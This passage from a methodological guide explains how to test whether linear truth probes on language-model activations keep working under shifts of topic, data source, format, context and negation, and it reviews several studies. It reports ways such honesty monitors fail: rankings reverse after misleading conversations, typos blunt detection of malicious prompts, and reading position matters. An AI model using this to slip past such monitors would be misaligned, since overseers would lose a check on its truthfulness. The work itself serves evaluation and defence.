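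Even when a word-based baseline scores at chance, the probe may be tracking something other than truth. If "Strasbourg" and "Germany" are missing from the baseline's training data, it can't learn that the two names often appear together, but the language model can learn this from its own training data. The toy probe from the first section, which relied on common pairings, would therefore easily beat the baseline. The log-probability that the language model assigns to each statement is a better comparison for that confound. Translation creates a similar problem, because a classifier trained on English words recognises few French ones and will score near chance whatever the probe is doing.

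### Sampling error and what pairing gains

An AUROC from a limited test set is only an estimate. Its standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the value that an unlimited supply of similar items would give. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, showed how to approximate it. For *n* true items, *n* false items and an AUROC of *A*, the formula that Grolleau, Tibshirani and Chen (2025), in *powerROC*, give becomes:

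SE² = *A*(1 − *A*) × [1 + (*n* − 1) × ((1 − *A*)/(2 − *A*) + *A*/(1 + *A*))] / *n*²

With *A* = 0.80 and *n* = 100, *A*(1 − *A*) is 0.16 and the two fractions add up to 0.611. So SE² = 0.16 × (1 + 99 × 0.611) / 10,000 = 0.00098, and the standard error is 0.031. The 95% interval runs from about 0.74 to 0.86.

Suppose the familiar and shifted items come from two unrelated sets of this size. The standard error of the difference between their AUROCs is √(0.031² + 0.031²) = 0.044, so a gap of 0.03 could easily be chance. Each set would need about 1,800 true and 1,800 false items to give an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 0.80 to 0.77 at the usual 5% significance level. Grolleau and colleagues mention a common rule of thumb of 100 of each, which is far too few for this comparison.

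Using the same facts in both conditions helps because some of the error is shared. If the sample happens to contain unusually easy facts, both scores go up and the difference between them changes less. Let *r* be the correlation between the two AUROC estimates over repeated samples of facts. Then:

SE of difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2*r* SE₁SE₂)

For two AUROCs near 0.80 on 100 true and 100 false items, this gives:

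| Correlation *r* | SE of difference | Smallest gap that is significant at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated sets) | 0.044 | 0.087 |
| 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.061 |
| 0.8 | 0.020 | 0.039 |
| 0.9 | 0.014 | 0.027 |

Pairing can therefore detect a gap of 0.03 only if the correlation *r* is about 0.88 or higher. This correlation depends on how similarly the probe ranks the facts in the two conditions, and a pilot run can provide an estimate.

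*A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) provides a correction for areas measured on the same cases. Truth probes need a little more care, because the true and false versions of a fact are themselves related, and negation swaps which of them is true. Resampling whole facts, a form of the bootstrap, takes care of both:

1. Draw 100 facts at random from the 100 test facts, allowing repeats.
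2. Take every version of each fact drawn, true and false, in both conditions.
3. Compute the two AUROCs and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat at least 1,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* follows the same principle, resampling whole questions and using the same resamples for both sides of a comparison.

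Both the formula and the bootstrap estimate zero error in a perfect score, although the probe could still misrank the next item. They also don't measure how much the score varies when the probe is retrained or the training facts change. To measure that, the tester has to train several probes.

### Leave-one-dataset-out tests

In a leave-one-dataset-out test, the tester trains a probe on all but one dataset, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. This is much easier than writing matched items because the datasets already exist, but it usually changes several axes at once.

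*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* uses this design as the second of its five stages. It scores its probes for answer reliability on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. On short answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a small network that reads a middle layer did as follows, averaged over three test sets:

| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 |
| Several other datasets, from the same task and a different one | 0.46 |
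| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 |

All five probes had the same number of training examples. The drop from 0.63 to 0.46 is a reasonable estimate of how much such a probe declines on a new dataset that resembles the ones in the collection. The probability that the model assigned to its own answer needs no training data and scored 0.57 at every stage, so on unfamiliar short answers it worked better than the probe, whatever caused the probe's decline.

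The table isn't enough to identify that cause. The probe trained on one dataset from the same task did worse than the probe trained on several datasets from a different task, but their training data differed in both task and variety. The paper acknowledges that answer length, subject matter and difficulty also vary. It also found no two earlier works that tested on the same combination of unfamiliar datasets, so performance drops from different publications are hard to compare.

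A test that changes only one axis supports a narrow conclusion. If a probe has an AUROC of 0.95 on 100 facts written as affirmative statements and 0.60 on the same facts negated, negation caused the drop on those facts, and adding negated statements to the training data is an obvious fix to try. But the result doesn't predict the probe's score on customer chats, where negation, format and topic change together. A probe may also pass separate tests on English negations and French affirmative sentences and still fail on French negations such as "Paris ne se trouve pas en France".

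## Holding out topic: subject matter, kind of truth and data source

A tester who wants to try a probe on a new topic usually takes another dataset, and doing so can change three different things. The subject matter may be new while the sentences keep their pattern. The task may be new, so that the model has to do a sum instead of recalling a fact. Or the data may come from a new source, whose authors wrote the false answers in a different way. For a probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France", with a random country in each false one, the three changes look like this:

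| What changes | False test item | How the error was made |
|---|---|---|
| Subject matter | The river Danube is in Peru. | Random country, as in training |
| Task | A shop has 12 pens and sells 5. It has 8 left. | Slip in arithmetic |
| Data source | The city of Strasbourg is in Germany. | A quiz writer chose a tempting answer |

The kind of truth can also change, for example from correct facts to sincere opinions, but that depends largely on who is speaking, so it belongs with the speaker axis. Truth probes have mostly worked well on new subject matter. On new tasks and new data sources, their performance has ranged from almost unchanged to near chance.

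### New subjects from the same source

Mishra and colleagues ran an unusually clean test of subject matter. The 500 exam facts described in the previous section come from MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the right and wrong versions, taking each wrong answer from the exam's options. The researchers then gave each text to four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, followed by a question about whether the answer was medically correct. The probes used the activations at the end of that question.

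Existing labels sorted 351 of the facts into 15 medical specialties. Mishra and colleagues trained probes on seven specialties, tested them on the other eight, and repeated this for five random divisions. The mean AUROC was 0.784 on new facts from the training specialties and 0.753 on facts from the held-out specialties, a drop of only 0.03.

Results from single divisions were much less stable than the average. For one model, the change ranged from a drop of 0.09 to a gain of 0.06 depending on which specialties were held out, so a tester should use several divisions and report their spread. Scores for individual specialties also ranged from 0.71 for rheumatology to 0.86 for nephrology, so a small average drop doesn't mean that a probe works equally well on every subject.

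The small drop is good evidence that the probes didn't depend on the vocabulary of particular specialties. It is much weaker evidence that they tracked truth, because the same exam supplied the wrong options in every specialty and the same model, Claude, rewrote them. Claude tended to make right answers longer than wrong ones, and a classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.77 on the rewritten answers. A probe trained on cardiology that relied partly on length could have used the same cue equally well on nephrology.

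Marks and Tegmark's probes worked across a much bigger change of content, from number comparisons to Spanish vocabulary, where the text-only baseline performed at chance. However, a model that had learned the facts could easily recognise the false statements in both sets. For the Spanish set, Marks and Tegmark gave half the words a random English meaning from the same list, rather than one chosen because a learner might confuse it with the right one. For example, "silla" ("chair") became "neighbor". Random errors keep the test simple, but they also make the false statements improbable as text.

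As a control, *The Geometry of Truth* trained probes on text that made no factual claims, labelled only by whether the last word was a language model's most likely or hundredth most likely continuation. These probes were accurate on Spanish vocabulary, where truth and likelihood almost coincide, but did worse than chance on some sets where likely statements tended to be false. So a high score on Spanish vocabulary doesn't by itself show that a probe tracks truth rather than likelihood, however different the training topic was.

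### The same subject from another source

Mishra and colleagues also kept the subject fixed and changed the source. They froze the MedQA probe and its layer, then tested it on MedMCQA, which contains questions from Indian medical entrance exams, and on the medical part of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark. Averaged over the four models, AUROC fell by 0.21 on MedMCQA and 0.12 on MMLU. For comparison, rewriting the MedQA facts as patients' questions, clinical notes or internet chat lowered AUROC by 0.10.

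To find out why MedMCQA was so hard, they made two altered versions of 100 of its items. In the first, Claude turned the short exam questions into longer patient stories, like those in MedQA, and kept both answers the same. In the second, it also rewrote the answers.

| Test set | Wording of the answers | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA, new facts | Claude's | 0.776 |
| MMLU, medical part | Original | 0.65 |
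| MedMCQA | Original | 0.561 |
| MedMCQA, questions rewritten | Original | 0.559 |
| MedMCQA, questions and answers rewritten | Claude's | 0.727 |

Making the questions look like MedQA raised their average length from 14 words to 58 but had no effect, which rules out the form of the question as a major cause of the drop. Mishra and colleagues then rule out subject matter and writing style because their largest estimates for the two add up to 0.149, less than the drop of 0.21. By elimination, they attribute the drop to how the exam's items were constructed, most plausibly to who wrote the wrong answers and how misleading those answers were meant to be.

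The elimination is less secure than it looks from these figures. The 0.10 drop for writing style was measured by choosing the best layer separately for each style, using the test data. When the layer was chosen on textbook-style text alone, the drop was 0.16. The tests on other exams fixed the layer in advance, so 0.16 is the fairer figure to compare with them. Adding the 0.03 drop for specialty gives 0.19, almost the whole drop on MedMCQA, and the 0.16 drop for writing style alone is larger than the drop on MMLU.

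The bottom row of the table is more direct evidence that the answers matter. The probe scored 0.727 on the same medical facts after Claude rewrote them, close to its score on MedQA. The original wrong answers in MedMCQA may be unusually deceptive, and rewriting may have made them less so. Alternatively, the probe may have partly learned how Claude words right and wrong answers, and rewriting may have put those cues back.

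A further result favors the second explanation, at least for MMLU. When Mishra and colleagues trained and tested probes on MedQA's original answer options, where word count is almost useless as a cue, the mean AUROC was only 0.653. The frozen probe got the same score on MMLU, whose answers also keep their original wording. The whole drop from MedQA to MMLU could therefore come from losing Claude's wording. Mishra and colleagues argue that answer length can't affect their comparisons, because they built the inputs for every condition by the same procedure. This is right for specialties and writing styles but not for the two other exams, which were scored with their original answers.

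For MedMCQA, a gap of about 0.09 remains even against the lower figure of 0.653. Harder wrong answers or gaps in what the models know could explain it. A reference probe trained and tested on MedMCQA's original answers would help show whether the probe fails to transfer or whether no linear probe does well on this test set.

The probes weren't relying on length alone. Mishra and colleagues also collected 84 medical questions that the public had posted on Reddit. They paired each with a correct claim from a doctor's reply and a false version of that claim with a small edit, such as a different drug or organ. Counting words scored 0.51 on these pairs. The frozen probes still reached 0.695 and 0.680 on the two larger models, but only 0.606 and 0.542 on the two smaller ones. The Reddit data looks less like MedQA than either exam does, so surface resemblance was a poor predictor of which test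 would be hardest.

### New tasks

Studies that test whether probes transfer between tasks usually also change what the probe predicts, from whether a given text is true to whether the model's own answer is correct.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) used seven sets of questions in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. They trained a linear probe on each set, mainly with Alibaba's model Qwen 2.5 7B, and tested it on the other six. Probes transferred well among three sets that call for general factual recall. On the biology set and the two arithmetic sets, probes trained on other sets did much worse than probes trained on the same set.

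More varied training data didn't solve the problem, as probes trained on six tasks still fell well short on the seventh. Azizian and colleagues also tried a larger non-linear classifier, made of 16 small networks with a mechanism for choosing among them, but it did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six tasks.

The title's claim about orthogonality may be too strong. Azizian and colleagues compared probes by the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. Most pairs had cosines below 0.5, and pairs with higher cosines tended to transfer better, with a correlation of 0.59. But a cosine below 0.5 does not necessarily mean that two probes are close to orthogonal. Two random directions in this model's 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so a cosine of 0.3 would indicate that the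 probes have a good deal in common.

A probe can transfer perfectly to another topic even if its cosine with that topic's own probe is zero. Suppose every true answer has the activation (2, 2) and every false one has (−2, −2). The probes *w* = (1, 0) and *w* = (0, 1) are at right angles, but both give every true answer a score of 2 and every false one a score of −2. Real activations have many correlated entries, so two probes can pick up the same signal from different entries. Armstrong and colleagues report a similar case on a small Qwen model. The directions for general science and for high-school biology had a cosine below 0.16, yet choosing biology answers with the science direction beat choosing them with the model's own probabilities by 20 percentage points.

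Azizian and colleagues have stronger evidence than the angles. For each task, they used that task's labels to find the best weighted sum of the six probes trained on the other tasks. This sum still did worse than an unconstrained probe trained on the task itself, so some of the useful information must lie outside the directions that the other six probes use.

They also tested how well a cutoff works when a probe transfers poorly. After training on six tasks, probes with the usual cutoff accepted 34% of wrong answers on the seventh, on average, and at least 69% in a fifth of runs. They then chose the cutoff by conformal prediction, which uses labelled examples to keep the share of wrong answers accepted below a set limit, provided that new data resemble the old. With a limit of 30%, the standard version accepted 25% of wrong answers on average, but still at least 47% in the worst fifth of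 runs. A more cautious version, designed for multiple tasks, brought the average down to 9%, but accepted only 24% of the right answers, compared with 52% at the usual cutoff. When a probe ranks answers badly, a stricter cutoff can reduce the errors it accepts, but only by rejecting most of the right answers too.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues found a similar pattern in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), using ten datasets that ranged from trivia to judging whether a film review is positive. Their probes read the activations at the words that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in a longer reply about the capital of Connecticut. The probes transferred between some tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts or common-sense reasoning. Elsewhere, the probes rarely beat an untrained baseline, the model's lowest raw output score among the answer's tokens. Every test on a new task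 should include a baseline of this kind.

Orgad and colleagues' scoring makes their results look better than they are. They report the larger of the AUROC and 1 minus the AUROC, to count cases where a signal has reversed, so an AUROC of 0.30 appears as 0.70 and no result can fall below 0.5. This makes sense for testing whether two tasks share any information, but for a frozen probe it hides the worst outcome, because a user who doesn't know the probe has reversed will trust the wrong answers. They also chose the layer and token that worked best on each test dataset. Transfer was weak despite both advantages.

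Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, report much better results on the same Qwen model that Azizian and colleagues used. They trained a detector on one of four question sets and tested it on the others, always using the same layer. Most AUROCs were between 0.75 and 0.93 when the detector read both the question and the model's answer. They conclude that one detector could work for a wide range of queries without retraining.

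Unlike the probes above, the detector is a small transformer, a non-linear network that reads all the tokens rather than one. This may have helped, but the choice of test data probably mattered more. Three of the four sets consist of short factual questions that the model answers from memory, and Azizian and colleagues also found good transfer within that group. Only the fourth, MMLU-Pro, has a different format and often needs several steps of reasoning. In every set, the false answers were the same model's own mistakes, so the way errors arose varied much less between sets than it does between two exam boards.

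The detector also worked before the model had answered, with most AUROCs between 0.72 and 0.88 from the question alone. At that point there is no claim to judge, so the detector can only estimate whether the model is likely to know the answer. Familiarity with a question may well look similar in trivia and in web searches. Bhatnagar and colleagues acknowledge that their method detects uncertainty and can't catch errors the model learned from incorrect training data. Such a detector could transfer perfectly and still miss every falsehood the model states with confidence.

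Side by side, the results conflict less than their conclusions do:

| Test | What the probe judged | What changed | Where false items came from | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and Tegmark | Statements it was given | Subject and skill | Random substitution throughout | Above 95% accuracy in larger models |
| Mishra and colleagues, specialties | Answers it was given | Subject | One exam, rewritten by Claude | AUROC fell by 0.03 |
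| Mishra and colleagues, other exams | Answers it was given | Exam and wording of answers | Different exam writers | AUROC fell by 0.12 and 0.21 |
| Azizian and colleagues | The model's own answers | Subject and task | The model's errors, which differ by task | Good within factual recall, poor elsewhere |
| Orgad and colleagues | The model's own answers | Subject and task | The model's errors, which differ by task | Rarely better than output scores |
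| Bhatnagar and colleagues | The model's own answers | Mostly the question set | The model's errors, mostly in factual recall | AUROC mostly 0.75 to 0.93 |

Probes transferred well when the false items in training and testing arose in much the same way, and mostly poorly when they didn't. The studies differ in many other ways, so this pattern suggests a cause but doesn't prove one. Holding out tasks such as arithmetic and counting tests format as much as topic, because these tasks also change the form of the question and the work the model has to do.

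### When to replace a topic test with a source test

A topic test is enough if only the subject matter will change in use. For example, an exam publisher might train a probe on its chemistry questions and want to use it on geology questions by the same writers. Holding out whole subjects imitates that situation well. It also shows which subjects the probe or the model is weak on, which a shuffled split would hide by averaging across subjects.

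Few intended uses are like this. The shop from the second section would have a probe trained on cities paired with randomly chosen countries, but its sales assistant will invent plausible features or exaggerate real ones rather than make random errors. A test on rivers with random countries would give the shop almost no reassurance. The source test should come first whenever a different person, program or model will produce the false claims in use, and a topic test can then check coverage.

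Swapping in a whole new dataset is the easiest source test, but it leaves the cause of any drop unclear, as MedMCQA did. It is better to keep the questions and right answers fixed and change only the wrong answers. For the question "What is the capital of Australia?", with the right answer "Canberra", a tester could use:

- **A random wrong answer:** "Lima", drawn from a list of capitals.
- **A tempting wrong answer:** "Sydney", written by a person to mislead.
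- **A generated wrong answer:** "Melbourne", written by another language model asked for a plausible error.

The tester scores the same frozen probe on all three versions. If the probe reaches 0.95 with random answers and 0.65 with tempting ones, the difference can't come from the subject, the question or the right answer. A reference probe trained on tempting answers shows whether a better score was possible. Each version also needs its own text-only baseline, including a simple word count, because a new author may remove one cue and add another.

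The model's own mistakes belong in a separate set. They most closely match the errors that a factual-error monitor will encounter, but they occur on questions where the model may not know the right answer. If the model has learned that Sydney is Australia's capital, a probe that scores "Sydney" as true may be reading the activations correctly. The tempting and generated answers avoid this problem if the tester keeps only questions that the model answers correctly in a plain setting.

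## Holding out format: statements, questions, prompts and conversations

A format test keeps each claim the same and changes how the text presents it. A probe trained on "Paris is in France" may later meet the same fact as a one-word answer, as a statement the model has to check, or halfway through a long reply. The facts carry over and so, usually, do the labels, which makes these tests cheap to build. But a new format tends to change several things at once, and a tester learns more by changing them separately:

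| Part of the format | In training | Changed version |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the claim | Paris is in France. | Which country is Paris in? France. |
| Evaluation instruction | None | "Is the following correct?" before the claim |
| Chat template | Plain text | The same words inside the markers that separate user and assistant turns |
| Answer length | One sentence | A paragraph that contains the claim |
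| Position of the claim | At the end | Followed by small talk |
| Token that the probe reads | The claim's full stop | The last token of the whole text |

The last two rows interact because information in these models flows only forward. Text after a claim can't change the activation at the claim's own full stop, so a probe that reads that token gives the same score whatever comes next. Later text can change the score of a probe that reads the end of the text. Text before the claim can affect both probes.

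### Evaluation prompts and the token that the probe reads

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* compares probes trained on bare statements with probes trained on the same statements inside evaluation prompts, mainly using Llama 3.1 8B. For simple facts about cities, the two kinds of probe had weight vectors almost at right angles. Probes can transfer despite this, as the previous section explained. Here, the bare-statement probes did much worse on the evaluation prompt at some layers but not at others, so someone who tested a single layer could have reported either a success or a failure.

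The paper attributes the change of direction mainly to the instruction to judge correctness. Its control experiments suggest that the reading position matters at least as much:

| Text before the statement | Text after it | Resulting truth direction |
|---|---|---|
| "Is the following correct?" | "Answer:" | Nearly orthogonal to the bare statement's |
| "Is the following correct?" | "Answer." | Almost the same as with the colon |
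| "Is the following correct?" | Nothing | Close to the bare statement's |
| "Green table running bright." | "Answer:" | Far from the bare statement's at most layers, but less far than with the question |

Much of the shift seems to come from probing a token where the model is about to give an answer, instead of the token that ends the claim. Removing the word "Answer" largely restored the original direction, even though the question was still in the prompt. Keeping "Answer:" and replacing the question with nonsense moved the direction a long way. Replacing the colon with a full stop made little difference, so punctuation isn't the cause.

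The question itself does have some effect. Probes trained on two-step sums reached an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple facts about cities with an evaluation prompt, but transferred only weakly without one. The nonsense opening didn't help.

### Harder claims in a familiar format

A claim can become harder for the model to evaluate without changing format. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* includes claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Lyon", and the same kind of claim about a list of five cities. On the five-city lists, a probe trained on two-city lists had an AUROC of only 0.57, while a probe trained on five-city lists reached 0.82. The two-city probe therefore missed information that a linear probe could have used, although even the five-city probe was far from perfect.

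The difficulty begins with lists of three. With two cities, the model can check whether both are in the named country, but a longer list requires counting. Similarly, probes trained on one-step sums did well on new one-step sums, worse on two-step sums and worst on three-step sums. Even probes trained on two-step sums stayed below 0.65 on three-step sums.

These failures are hard to interpret because the paper didn't check whether the models could answer the questions. The longer lists and sums also make the texts longer. A format test should therefore use claims that need the same number of steps in every version and that the model gets right when asked directly.

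### From statements to answers

Transfer looks much better in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, by Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025). They trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to trivia questions. They conclude that truth probes generalize from statements to question answering.

The reading position helps reconcile the two papers. Bao and colleagues read the last token of the answer itself, such as the letter "B" or the end of a name, where the claim was complete and the text ended, as in training. When an evaluation prompt ends in "Answer:", the probe is applied before the model has responded. Bao and colleagues also trained on six topics combined and included negated statements, whereas the other paper trained each probe on a single task.

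They also set a low bar. In their tests on logically altered statements, Bao and colleagues count any AUROC above 0.5 as successful transfer. Their trial of a practical use gives a better idea of how much the probe helps. Of the trivia answers they sampled from the model, 55.3% were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were correct. For every 1,000 answers, this works out as follows:

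| | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled | 553 | 447 |
| Accepted by the probe | 514 | 288 |
| Share accepted | 93% | 65% |

The filter rejected few correct answers, but it let through almost two-thirds of the wrong ones.

Worked examples in the prompt generally improved the probes' scores. Scores on MMLU were almost the same whether all five examples were correct or three of them were wrong, so the probes were responding to the last answer and not to the general accuracy of the text. The test on summaries is less convincing because Bao and colleagues took the true summaries from one collection and the false ones from another, so a probe could have scored well by detecting which collection a summary came from.

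Bao and colleagues also trained new reference probes on MMLU itself, and these generally did worse on other MMLU questions than the probes trained on simple statements. Simple statements may be cleaner training data because the model knows most of them. A reference probe's score is therefore a lower bound on what a linear probe could attain, and a frozen probe can beat it.

### Conversations in which the claim comes early

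In a chat, a false claim is often followed by something else. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) turned 5,202 true and false statements into three kinds of short conversation that ended with the claim. They made a longer version of each by adding unrelated small talk. They ran the texts through two 8-billion-parameter models and applied the probes to the last token.

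Probes trained on bare statements did well on the short conversations and very poorly on the longer ones. Training on a short conversation instead didn't help. The tests on short and longer conversations all used topics left out of training, so the change of topic can't explain the failure.

The claim's own activations can't explain the failure either. They are the same in both versions at the claim's last token, since the small talk comes later. The probe was reading at a different position. A monitor that can locate the claims in a reply can avoid this failure by scoring each one at its last token.

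As a different remedy, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens ended every conversation, in training and in testing, with a fixed phrase asking the model whether the conversation contained a lie. Transfer from short to long conversations improved greatly for all three kinds, with a slight loss on some of the short ones. A phrase that asked the model to count letters also helped, though less. Part of the benefit therefore comes from ending every conversation with the same words, and part from asking about truth.

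Their probe isn't ready for use in a live chat. Before scoring, they subtracted the average activation for each format and topic, which requires a set of similar conversations. This works best if the set has equal numbers of true and false replies. Suppose true replies score around 1 and false ones around −1. With equal numbers, the average is 0, and a cutoff at 0 separates them well. If 95% of replies are true, the average is 0.9, so true replies score around 0.1 after subtraction, and ordinary variation will push many of them below the cutoff.

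### Typing errors and unusual wording

A fixed closing phrase also protects against typing errors. David and colleagues found that their probe caught fewer malicious prompts after a few ordinary typos, and they traced the problem to where the typos occurred. A typo rotated the activation at that token by 43 to 56 degrees on average, but the effect fell to less than 15% of its original size within about ten tokens. A probe that reads only the end of a message is therefore most sensitive to errors in the last few words.

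The table shows how many percentage points of detection each type of probe lost, at a false-alarm rate of 1%:

| What the probe reads | Slips mostly near the end | A typo in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the message | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Average of the last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| All tokens, equally weighted after a small network | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| All tokens, with learned weights | 0.5 | 3.8 |

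Reading more tokens solved the problem of errors near the end of the message, but errors throughout the message still affected every design, and equal weighting made things much worse. A more complex classifier at the last token did no better than a linear one. The most effective fix for a probe that reads one token was to add about 30 fixed words or word pieces after the message and retrain the probe to read the last of them. It then lost only 0.6 points to errors near the end, compared with 3.7 for a probe trained on messages with typing errors. These probes detect malicious intent, so the exact losses may not carry over to truth probes.

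In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, or by changing the word order to resemble the speech of Yoda from *Star Wars*. They then trained and tested new probes on the altered text, so they measured the reference probe's score and not the frozen probe's. Probes for Llama 3.1 8B scored an AUROC of at least 0.96 on plain statements, and their scores fell as the text became less probable to the model.

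Haller and colleagues conclude that the model's representation of truth depends on familiar wording. The evidence fits this, but the alterations may also have made some claims unreadable. On plain statements, the model's true-or-false verdicts got worse faster than the probes did. Haller and colleagues found a similar decline when they repeated the analysis on MMLU questions that the model answered correctly. However, answering the original questions correctly doesn't show that the model could still understand the altered ones.

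Typos can also change the claim. "Thallium has the symbol Tl" becomes false if a typo turns "Tl" into "Tk". A tester should leave unchanged any names, numbers and symbols that determine the label, and check that the model still answers the altered question correctly. For a chat probe, most of the typos should go in the user's messages, because models rarely make typos.

### Text that comes before the claim

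Earlier text can change the score even at the claim's own full stop, and sometimes it should. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, placed premises before a claim and measured how the probe's probability for it changed. For example, the claim that some children are wet becomes much more likely after a description of them playing in water. They then replaced the relevant premise with an unrelated one or with random characters, and divided the size of the resulting change by the change that the relevant premise had caused:

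error score = |probability after irrelevant text − probability alone| / |probability after relevant premise − probability alone|

If the relevant premise raises a claim from 0.50 to 0.80 and an unrelated premise raises it to 0.74, the error score is 0.24/0.30 = 0.8. A perfect probe would have an error score of 0.

On school science questions, a logistic regression probe, trained without premises on Llama 2 7B, had an error score of 0.90 for unrelated premises and 1.04 for random characters. Irrelevant text moved its output about as much as relevant text did. A probe trained with relevant premises did better, scoring 0.58 and 0.52. These scores need some caution, because dividing by a very small effect gives a large error. Even so, they show that adding realistic context to the training data reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

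Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, compared directions instead of scores. They prompted four models to support and to refute each statement, and subtracted the activations for the false response from those for the true one. Then they measured the angle between the vector they got with context and the one they got without it. The two vectors were almost at right angles in early layers and closest in the middle ones. Context turned the vector further when it contradicted what the model had learned than when it agreed. At the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, contradictory context turned the vector 13 to 22 degrees further than various kinds of random text did.

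The angles reveal less about truth than the title suggests, because they don't depend on the truth labels. If someone relabelled a true statement as false, its vectors with and without context would both reverse, and the angle between them would stay the same. The angle measures how context changes the difference between supporting a claim and refuting it. A large angle is a reason to test a frozen probe on such contexts, but it doesn't show that the probe will fail.

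Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested frozen probes, mainly on the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. They applied their probe to the model's representation of the word "Yes" or "No" after a question. The probe ranked answers correctly at first, but its ranking reversed after the user had declared an "opposite day" and the model had given a couple of wrong answers. Adding opposite-day examples to the training data produced a more robust probe.

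Even this probe failed in longer conversations. In one scripted conversation, the assistant praises the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. Afterwards, the probe still ranked answers to general science questions correctly, but it ranked false answers about the conversation's subject above true ones. The model's accuracy followed the same pattern, falling from 99% to 95% on general questions and from 78% to zero on questions about chakras. A tester who checked only general facts after the conversation would have missed the inversion.

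Replaying another model's text had a similar effect, so the reversal doesn't require the model to have written the conversation. The reversal was much weaker after a clearly fictional story, and the smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, showed little change. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the probe's ranking switched back and forth depending on which side was speaking. Lampinen and colleagues take this as evidence of role play, which would make the reversal partly an effect of the speaker. They tested only a few conversations, so it is unknown how often ordinary chats cause such reversals.

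### When a changed score is an error

Before measuring how context affects a probe, the tester has to decide what the right label is with the context included. A good rule is to ask whether someone who knows the facts would change the label after reading the context.

| Context | Claim | Label with the context |
|---|---|---|
| The photograph shows four children swimming. | The children are wet. | True; without the photograph there was nothing to judge |
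| We are planning a road trip through Texas. | Paris is in the United States. | True, because the claim is now about Paris, Texas |
| An old guidebook puts Paris in Spain. | Paris is in France. | Still true |
| Bananas contain potassium. | Paris is in France. | Still true |
| In this novel, the sea has covered Paris. | Paris is under water. | Unclear until the claim specifies the novel or the real world |

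The context should change the probe's output in the first two rows but not in the next two. Claims like the one in the last row should be reworded or left out.

The labels also depend on what the probe is for. Bao and colleagues point out that a summary can be faithful to a document that is itself false. If a shop wants its assistant to follow the product sheet, the label should record agreement with the sheet, and a score that changes with the sheet is correct. If a user tells a model to give the opposite of every answer, "No" is still a false answer to "Is Paris in France?", but the model isn't lying to that user by giving it.

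Because AUROC doesn't depend on the cutoff, the tester should also report how many claims cross the frozen cutoff when the added context shouldn't matter.

### A minimum format test for a chat probe

Suppose a probe was trained on bare statements and will monitor a chat assistant. The tester takes 100 new facts that the model answers correctly in a plain chat, writes a right and a wrong answer for each, and puts every answer into eight versions:

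| Version | Text | Compare with | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bare statement | – | Familiar score |
| 2 | Question and full-sentence answer, as plain text | 1 | The question |
| 3 | The same words in the chat template | 2 | The template |
| 4 | Two neutral sentences, then the answer | 3 | Length |
| 5 | The answer, then the same two sentences | 4 | Position of the claim |
| 6 | Version 3 with typing errors in the question | 3 | Surface changes |
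| 7 | Version 3 after ten turns on another subject | 3 | Irrelevant context |
| 8 | Version 3 after ten turns in which the assistant gets other facts about the subject wrong | 7 | Misleading context |

The neutral sentences should be the same for right and wrong answers, so that length doesn't distinguish them, and they shouldn't hint at the answer. In version 8, the earlier errors should concern facts outside the test set, because otherwise the probe may just detect a repeated sentence.

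The tester runs the frozen probe at the end of the claim and again at the end of the reply. At the end of the claim, versions 3 and 5 should get the same scores, apart from rounding, because the text up to that point is identical. If they don't, the code is probably reading the wrong token.

Each version needs its own AUROC and its own share of true and false claims classified correctly at the frozen cutoff. With 100 facts, this test can detect failures as large as those in long conversations, but a gap of less than about 0.04 may be chance even when the paired scores are closely related. If there is time for only three versions besides the first, versions 3, 5 and 8 are the best choices because they cover the chat format and the two changes that harmed performance most in the studies of conversations.

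If the probe works at the end of the claim but fails at the end of the reply, the simplest remedy is to score each sentence at its end. When claims are hard to locate, the alternative is to add a fixed closing phrase, but the probe must then be retrained with that phrase and retested on all eight versions. Neither remedy fixes a failure on version 8, where the misleading text comes before the claim. That failure calls for training on examples set in similar conversations, then testing on new conversations about subjects not in the training data.

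## Holding out polarity: affirmative and negated statements

A polarity test inserts "not" into statements that a probe can already classify and reverses their labels. The facts and nearly all the words stay the same, so a probe that tracks truth should rank true statements above false ones as reliably in the new set as in the old one.

Levinstein and Herrmann ran this test in 2023 on their rebuilt version of Azaria and Mitchell's probes, using a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters. The table gives the range of the probes' accuracy across three late layers. About half the negated statements were true, so guessing would score about 0.50.

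| Training data | Affirmative science facts | Negated science facts |
|---|---|---|
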